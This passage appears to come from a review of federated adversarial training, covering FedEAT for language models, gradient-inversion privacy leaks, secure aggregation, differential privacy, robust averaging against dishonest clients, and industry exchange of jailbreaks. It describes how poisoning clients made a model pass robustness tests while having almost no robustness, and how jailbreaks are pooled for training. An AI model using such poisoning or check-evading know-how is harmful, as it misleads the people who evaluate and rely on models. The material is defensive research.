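LoRA does much less to reduce the computation spent searching for attacks, since every attack step still runs forward and backward through the whole model. In a preliminary test with ViT-L, LoRA-FA reduced the time per epoch by 31%. With ten attack steps, skipping the weight gradients in the final update alone would save only about 4% of the computation. The measured saving is close to the 33% expected if full training also computed unneeded weight gradients during the attack. A more careful implementation of full training would skip those gradients, which might remove much of LoRA-FA's speed advantage.

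Clients also can't shorten the search for adversarial examples much without losing robustness. When Qi and colleagues reduced it from ten steps to three, accuracy against PGD fell from 57.5% to 50.7%, while clean accuracy rose by less than a percentage point.

### FedEAT: federated language models

*FedEAT* (Pang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies embedding-space attacks to federated language models. Each client uses PGD to change the embeddings of its prompts by a limited amount, then trains the model to give the correct answer anyway. The clients train LoRA weights on a public set of instructions and answers, whereas the continuous methods described earlier taught models to refuse harmful requests.

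The objective printed in the paper subtracts the loss under attack, so minimising it would make the model more vulnerable. The paper's algorithm correctly minimises that loss.

The server combines the clients' weights by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. For a single weight, this is the ordinary median. If five clients return 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 9.0, the average is 2.72 but the median is 1.2, so one faulty or malicious client has little influence. But an honest client with unusual data can also look like an outlier. In a preliminary test for Lorica, a malicious client's update overlapped with those of some honest clients.

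Pang and colleagues tested four models with about two to seven billion parameters on four tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive or whether two questions mean the same thing. The attacks came from an existing collection of altered sentences, such as a review with the words "and false is not true" added. Attack success rate here means the share of correct answers that become wrong after the change.

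This measure can be misleading, because a model that answers more questions correctly before the attack has more correct answers that the attack can change. The last two columns of the table show the share of questions that the model still answers correctly after the attack, calculated from the published success rates and clean accuracies. The calculation assumes that both figures come from the same questions.

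| Model | Attack success, federated averaging | Attack success, FedEAT | Correct under attack, federated averaging | Correct under attack, FedEAT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Phi-3-mini | 25.9% | 25.2% | 56.9% | 55.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 15.0% | 16.6% | 51.4% | 56.4% |
| Zephyr-7B | 17.6% | 14.4% | 59.8% | 60.1% |

FedEAT lowered the attack success rate most on Zephyr, but Zephyr answered hardly any more questions correctly under attack. On Mistral the attack success rate rose, yet the model answered more questions correctly under attack because its clean accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.1%. The table leaves out Gemma, the fourth model, because it answered "yes" to every question in three of the four tasks and so appeared immune to attack.

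These results are weak evidence that FedEAT makes language models more robust. The differences are small, and the altered sentences weren't found by searching for inputs that fool the trained model. The tests also don't include GCG, PAIR or any other attempt to obtain harmful replies, so they can't show whether continuous training still protects a model when the training is federated rather than done on one machine.

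### From test hardware to real clients

FedProphet's results come from simulated devices. The list for CIFAR-10 includes phone chips and old graphics cards with 1 to 4 GB of memory, enough for the 302 MB that VGG16 needs. Memory is scarce only because the simulation makes at most 20% of it available for training, on the assumption that other programs use the rest. That assumption is reasonable for a phone in use, but less so for one that trains while charging overnight.

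Qi and colleagues measured time and memory on real machines, including the Jetson AGX Orin, a computer used in self-driving vehicles. It has 32 GB of memory, far more than most phones. One epoch of Lorica with ViT-L took 1,380 seconds on the Orin, so the planned 50 rounds of five local epochs would take about four days. The accuracy results came from simulated clients running on four data-centre GPUs.

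Language models are even harder to train on small devices, because the weights of a seven-billion-parameter model alone take up 14 GB. LoRA reduces the memory needed for gradients and optimiser state, but the device still needs the original weights for every attack step. Pang and colleagues don't report memory use or running times, and they tested models from 2023 and 2024 that are small by present standards.

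Training in blocks could reduce this requirement. If a seven-billion-parameter model were divided into seven equal blocks, each block's weights would take up about 2 GB. Tang and colleagues suggest extending FedProphet to language models and combining it with LoRA and lower-precision numbers. Attacking the middle blocks during training would resemble latent adversarial training, which already perturbs a language model's hidden states. The right loss for a middle block is less clear, because a small output layer that can recognise a cat in an image may not be able to judge whether a long reply is harmful.

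## What federation protects, and other ways to pool attack examples

Clients take on the extra work of federated training so that their data never leave their own machines. But each client still sends the server an update computed from its data. Someone who sees the update can sometimes work out what those data were, and adversarial training can make this easier. Engineers can protect the updates, but some protections reduce accuracy and others make it harder to detect a dishonest client. Developers of language models can instead exchange the attacks they have found and train on them separately.

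### What an update reveals

Suppose a client trains a linear classifier with the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b on a single example, (0.5, 0.4), and sends the gradient to the server. The gradient for b is the prediction error, say −0.35, and the gradient for each weight is that error multiplied by the matching input. The server receives −0.175, −0.14 and −0.35. It can recover the example by dividing the first two numbers by the third, which gives 0.5 and 0.4.

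Larger batches protect the examples better, because the client sends only the average gradient for the batch. Deep networks also make the examples harder to recover. But *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025) presents ways to recover training images from the gradients of convolutional layers and from small batches, which earlier methods of this kind handled badly.

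The server is the most obvious party that might try to reconstruct a client's data. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) describes a "semi-curious" adversary that tries to do this using only the updates the client shares. Encrypting the connection doesn't stop the server, because it decrypts the updates when it receives them. Malicious software on a client's device could learn more, since it can see the gradient for each example before the client averages the gradients.

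It is less clear how well these attacks work in practice. Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, found that the published attacks were impractical when clients updated their batch-normalisation statistics during training, but they built one that works in this case too. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Invert*, showed that compressing gradients, which can save bandwidth, protects data less than earlier tests had suggested. They trained a model on other data to turn gradients back into inputs, and this model broke existing defences for both images and text.

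### Adversarially trained models leak more

In *Privacy Leakage of Adversarial Training Models in Federated Learning Systems*, Zhang, Chen and Li (2022) compared adversarially trained ImageNet networks with ordinary ones and gave two reasons why the adversarially trained ones leak more.

The first reason is that an image leaves a stronger trace in the gradient when the model is less sure of the correct class. If the model gives that class a probability of 95% on a clean image, the trace is proportional to 0.05. An attack that lowers the probability to 30% raises that figure to 0.7, or 14 times as much. The second reason is that the internal features of an adversarially trained network keep more of an image's visible structure, so an attacker can more easily turn them back into a recognisable picture. The attacker recovers the altered image, which looks almost the same as the private original.

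With a batch size of 256, the researchers recovered nearly perfect features for about 3,500 of 5,000 test images when the model was an adversarially trained ResNet-18, and for fewer than 1,000 when it was an ordinary ResNet-18. Earlier attacks had produced clear pictures only from batches of one or a few images.

These figures describe a bad case for the client, because the attacker controls the server, each client makes only one update before sending it, and the count uses the best of five batches for each image. The method also assumes that no two images in a batch share a class. In a random batch of 256 from 1,000 equally common classes, an image has about a 23% chance of sharing its class with another. With CIFAR-10's ten classes, nearly every image would share its class with another. Shah and colleagues' clients made hundreds of updates between communication rounds, which this attack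 doesn't cover. Still, the experiment shows that a large batch gives much less protection in adversarial training than in ordinary training.

Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier findings that attackers can more easily tell whether a particular example was in an adversarially trained model's training data, and can use such a model to generate images that resemble the training images. Both attacks can target the finished model, so protecting the updates alone can't prevent them.

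### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets the server compute the sum of the clients' updates without seeing any individual update. In a common design, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number. One client adds it to its update and the other subtracts it from its own.

Take three clients with updates of 0.2, 0.5 and −0.1. A and B share the number 7.3, A and C share 2.1, and B and C share −4.0. The clients send:

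- A: 0.2 + 7.3 + 2.1 = 9.6
- B: 0.5 − 7.3 − 4.0 = −10.8
- C: −0.1 − 2.1 + 4.0 = 1.8

The random numbers cancel in the sum, which is 0.6, the same as for the original updates. Practical protocols use whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, so that a masked update reveals nothing. They also include a way to remove the masks of clients that drop out. The guarantee fails if the server colludes with enough clients.

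Because the sum is unchanged, the method loses no accuracy apart from small rounding errors, whether or not the clients run an attack search. It requires extra communication and some extra computation, but the computation is small compared with running ten attack steps on every image.

The sum can still leak, however. If four clients each compute one gradient on 64 images, the server gets the same average as from one client with 256 images, the batch size in Zhang, Chen and Li's test. Secure aggregation therefore protects clients best when many take part in each round.

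### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single training example, from the updates or from the finished model. It requires that

P[ M(D) in S ] ≤ e^p · P[ M(D′) in S ] + δ

where M is the training procedure, D and D′ are any two datasets that differ in one example, and S is any set of possible results. The allowance δ is very small, often 10⁻⁵. Researchers normally write the privacy parameter p as ε, but it has nothing to do with the perturbation budget. If p is 1, including your photograph makes any result at most e ≈ 2.7 times as likely, apart from δ. A smaller p gives stronger privacy.

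At each training step, the standard method, DP-SGD, limits the size of each example's gradient to a maximum C, then adds random noise with a standard deviation of σC to the sum of the gradients. Suppose four examples have gradients of 0.5, −1, 2 and 12 for a single weight, C is 3 and σ is 1. The method reduces 12 to 3, which gives a sum of 4.5 and an average of 1.1. The noise has a standard deviation of 3 on the sum, or 0.75 on the average, so it could hide most of the signal. With 4,000 examples in the same proportions, the noise on the average would be only 0.00075. The total privacy loss also depends on the number of training steps and on how the batches are chosen.

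Adversarial training can use DP-SGD without extra noise for the attack search. PGD computes each perturbation from only that example and the current weights, so clipping the resulting gradient still limits the example's influence. But adversarial examples tend to have larger gradients than clean ones, so clipping removes more of the signal. Adversarial training also benefits from large networks and many passes through the data, and both make private training harder.

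The guarantee usually covers a single example, not everything a client holds. It weakens roughly in proportion to the number of examples, so a p of 1 for one photograph becomes about 100 for someone with 100 photographs in the data, and protecting a whole client takes more noise.

It also matters who adds the noise. If the server adds it, clients have to trust the server with their exact updates. If each of 100 clients adds enough noise to hide its own update, the standard deviation of the noise in the sum is ten times what it needs to be. With secure aggregation, each client can add a tenth as much noise, because the server can recover only the sum.

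### What privacy costs in accuracy

*End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) cites results in which DP-SGD reached 56.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a p of 1. The same kind of network reaches more than 95% without privacy. The paper's own method reached 82.96%, but its guarantee is weaker because it protects only the images, not their labels.

Neither result includes adversarial training. But robust accuracy can't be higher than clean accuracy, so even if adversarial training hadn't lowered the DP-SGD network's clean accuracy, the network couldn't have exceeded 56.4% under attack. The best non-private model described earlier reached 73.7% under attack.

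*A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy* (2022) judges the loss of accuracy unacceptable when p is 1 or less, and reports much longer training times. Developers often choose a far larger p instead. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) tuned DP-SGD to reach at least 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which took a p above 3,000. The formal guarantee is meaningless at that level, because e³⁰⁰⁰ has about 1,300 digits. Yet DP-SGD still worked well in tests. The most private of five alternatives without such guarantees leaked ten times as much about which examples were in the training data, and was slightly less accurate. Adding a little noise may therefore be worthwhile, as long as nobody presents it to clients as a guarantee of privacy.

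Private training may also make a network easier to attack. In *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2020), researchers trained only the last layers of a CIFAR-10 network, which reached 81.3% accuracy without privacy and 70.1% with DP-SGD. Images lay closer to the private network's decision boundaries, so smaller changes could alter its predictions. The researchers thought the gap in clean accuracy was too large to usefully compare the networks' accuracy under FGSM and PGD.

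*Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019) combines adversarial training with private training. With a p of 2 on CIFAR-10, its method improved average accuracy by 14.6% over DP-SGD, and accuracy stayed fairly steady as the attacks became stronger. The researchers increased the search to 200 attack steps in training, which takes about 134 times the computation of ordinary training by the finer count used earlier. The paper compares its method with other private methods, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy an adversarially trained network loses from adding privacy. Measuring that would require training the same network with the same attack search, with and without the noise, and testing both versions under AutoAttack.

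### Averaging that resists dishonest clients

Privacy methods protect clients from a curious server, but a client can also be dishonest. It might send a harmful update to ruin the model or to make it easier to attack later. With plain averaging, a single large enough update can do this, so researchers have developed rules that limit the influence of unusual updates. They include:

- **Median.** The server sorts the clients' values for each weight and takes the middle one.
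- **Trimmed mean.** The server averages only the values closest to the median. With n clients, of which up to f may be dishonest, the version that Zizzo and colleagues used keeps n − 2f values.
- **Krum.** For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then keeps the single update with the lowest total.
- **Bulyan.** The server uses Krum repeatedly to select n − 2f updates and then takes a trimmed mean of those.

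Suppose five clients return 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 2.0 and 9.0 for one weight, and the server allows for one dishonest client. The plain average is 2.86. The median is 1.2, while the trimmed mean and Krum both give 1.1. All three rules keep the 9.0 from distorting the result. But the 2.0 may come from an honest hospital with unusual patients, and the trimmed mean and Krum leave it out too. The median would still be 1.2 if that hospital had returned 1.3.

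Adversarial training makes this problem worse, because honest clients' models drift further apart as the attack search gets stronger. The shared model may most need data from the hospital with unusual scans. SFAT favours clients with a low adversarial loss, so a dishonest client could also report a falsely low loss to gain a little extra weight.

These rules also waste computation. With 51 clients and protection against 24 dishonest ones, the trimmed mean keeps only three of the 51 values for each weight. Krum keeps one client's update, so the work the other 50 clients did to search for attacks is not used to update the model in that round.

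### A model that only looks robust

Zizzo and colleagues tested the rules with 51 clients, using the largest number of dishonest clients each rule was designed to withstand. The table gives their results on handwritten digits.

| Averaging rule | Dishonest clients | Clean accuracy | Accuracy against PGD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain average | 0 | 99.1% | 90.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 0 | 99.0% | 92.8% |
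| Trimmed mean | 24 | 94.0% | 46.2% |
| Bulyan | 0 | 99.1% | 92.7% |
| Bulyan | 12 | 96.6% | 79.0% |
| Krum | 0 | 97.4% | 81.8% |
| Krum | 24 | 88.4% | 82.0% |

Under the trimmed mean, dishonest clients halved the model's robustness but reduced its clean accuracy by only five points. A server that tracked only clean accuracy could easily have missed the damage. The 46.2% was the highest value during training, and robustness fell quickly afterwards. Bulyan did better, but it faced half as many dishonest clients, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

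Krum's last figure in the table is misleading, though it makes Krum look like the best method. Under a more suitable attack, the model's accuracy was 0.3%. On images of clothing, it fell from an apparent 67.4% to 4.2%. The dishonest clients had produced a model that passed the server's usual test but had almost no robustness. The same manipulation didn't work against the trimmed mean or Bulyan.

A server can reduce this risk by testing with several kinds of attack, as AutoAttack does, including some that don't use gradients. It should also investigate a sudden loss of clean accuracy, such as Krum's nine-point drop. But the server may have little test data of its own, and if clients run the tests instead, dishonest ones can report false results.

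The averaging rules in later methods such as FedEAT and Lorica still limit the influence of unusual updates. Lorica's separate models for groups of similar clients could help if several hospitals have the same uncommon kind of scan, but not if only one does.

### Hiding updates and checking them

All these rules require the server to compare individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. A federation therefore can't combine ordinary secure aggregation with Krum or a trimmed mean, and using those rules means letting the server see updates that may reveal private data. Readers can easily miss this conflict because *FAT*, by Zizzo and colleagues, uses "secure aggregation" to mean the robust averaging rules themselves.

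One compromise is to add up updates securely within small groups and then compare the group averages. With 50 clients in ten groups of five, the server sees ten averages and can reject one that looks wrong. But rejecting a group because of one dishonest client also discards the updates of four honest ones, and ten dishonest clients, one in each group, could spoil every average. Smaller groups would discard fewer honest updates but give each client less privacy.

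Differential privacy could help with both problems, since limiting the size of each client's update also limits the damage it can do. But under secure aggregation the server can't check that a client has respected the limit. Clients would have to prove it cryptographically, which takes more computation.

### Evidence from real systems

The federated adversarial training results described so far come from simulated clients or test machines. None of the papers documents a system in regular use, so they don't show how the method performs in practice when clients disconnect, data change over time or a real attacker tries to sabotage the model. An organisation might use the method without publishing anything about it.

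### Sharing attacks instead of updates

Federated training gives a model access to private examples. A developer who mainly lacks knowledge of attacks may not need federated training, because developers can share the attacks themselves.

Sharing attack examples works much better for language models than for images. An adversarial scan with a budget of 8/255 looks almost identical to the original, so a hospital that can't share the scan can't share the altered version either. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, usually contains no private data. Sharing attacks also means the recipient doesn't have to search for them.

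A public dataset is the simplest way to share attack examples. It may contain harmful requests, as HarmBench does, or complete attacks. Requests alone are of limited use, since training on them without an attack search hardly changed GCG's success rate in Xhonneux and colleagues' tests. Complete attacks are more useful, but attackers can use them too, so developers have good reason not to publish ones that still work.

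Crowdsourced red teaming collects attacks from many people who try to break a model, often for prizes. People can invent rewordings and stories that a token search would never find, and continuous adversarial training handles these attacks worst. Some participants may keep or sell their attacks instead of submitting them, and a developer may not want outsiders to test an unreleased model. To measure how much the collected attacks help, a developer would have to train one copy of a model with them and one without, then search for new attacks on both. None of the studies described above does this with crowdsourced attacks.

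EFAT's exchange of altered public images gives some indirect evidence that sharing attacks helps, though part of the benefit came from having public data. The Gemini results show the main limitation, since old injections mostly failed against the newer model while new searches still found injections that worked. A pool of attacks is therefore most useful as a starting point for further searches.

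### Exchange between AI developers

The best-documented exchange is run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement covering three kinds of information:

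- weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks, adversarial inputs and data poisoning
- threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

Later that year, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) reported that the details of how members used the agreement were unclear. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 then reported that members had shared "jailbreak repositories" and safety protocols, and that the Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier developers. Its issue brief from May, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists the permitted uses, which include generating synthetic data to fine-tune a model against known safety gaps. Members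 may therefore use shared attacks for adversarial training.

The brief says that sharing has led to concrete improvements at member firms, but it doesn't say how many attacks the firms exchanged, whether any of them trained on those attacks or how much attack success rates fell. The Forum is also reporting on its own programme, so outsiders can't tell whether the exchange saves its members much searching for attacks.

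Companies may hold back information because they fear regulatory penalties, legal liability and losing ground to competitors, according to the brief. A company might also prefer not to tell a competitor about a weakness if doing so created a duty to report it to the government. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies can share under antitrust and export-control law.

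American senators have tried to remove part of the antitrust risk. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that they had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, it would let companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. OpenAI's policy chief said the company didn't need a waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Companies have also asked for a much broader exemption that would let them slow development together. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that the Trump administration criticised this request.

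Companies could also search for attacks on each other's models. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating an agreement to do this with their commercial models, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026). Neither company would retain the other's data from the tests. That would probably stop the tester from training its own models on the results, but the tested company could still learn from any failures the tester reported.

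Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* describes an August 2026 plan by an alliance of more than 120 organisations to share lessons from failures. Members would confidentially report security incidents and near misses involving AI systems, and the exchange could publish reusable tests and detection rules. Near misses could be especially useful for training because companies rarely publicise an attack that almost worked. The plan was still a draft, and organisations may hesitate to report failures that could embarrass them or expose them to lawsuits.

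Developers who receive many attacks also have to decide which ones justify retraining. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a common rating system, modelled on one that security engineers use for software flaws. The system grades a jailbreak by the capabilities it gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. A developer could retrain at once for a simple attack that works on many harmful requests, and wait until the next scheduled run to deal with one that works on a single request.
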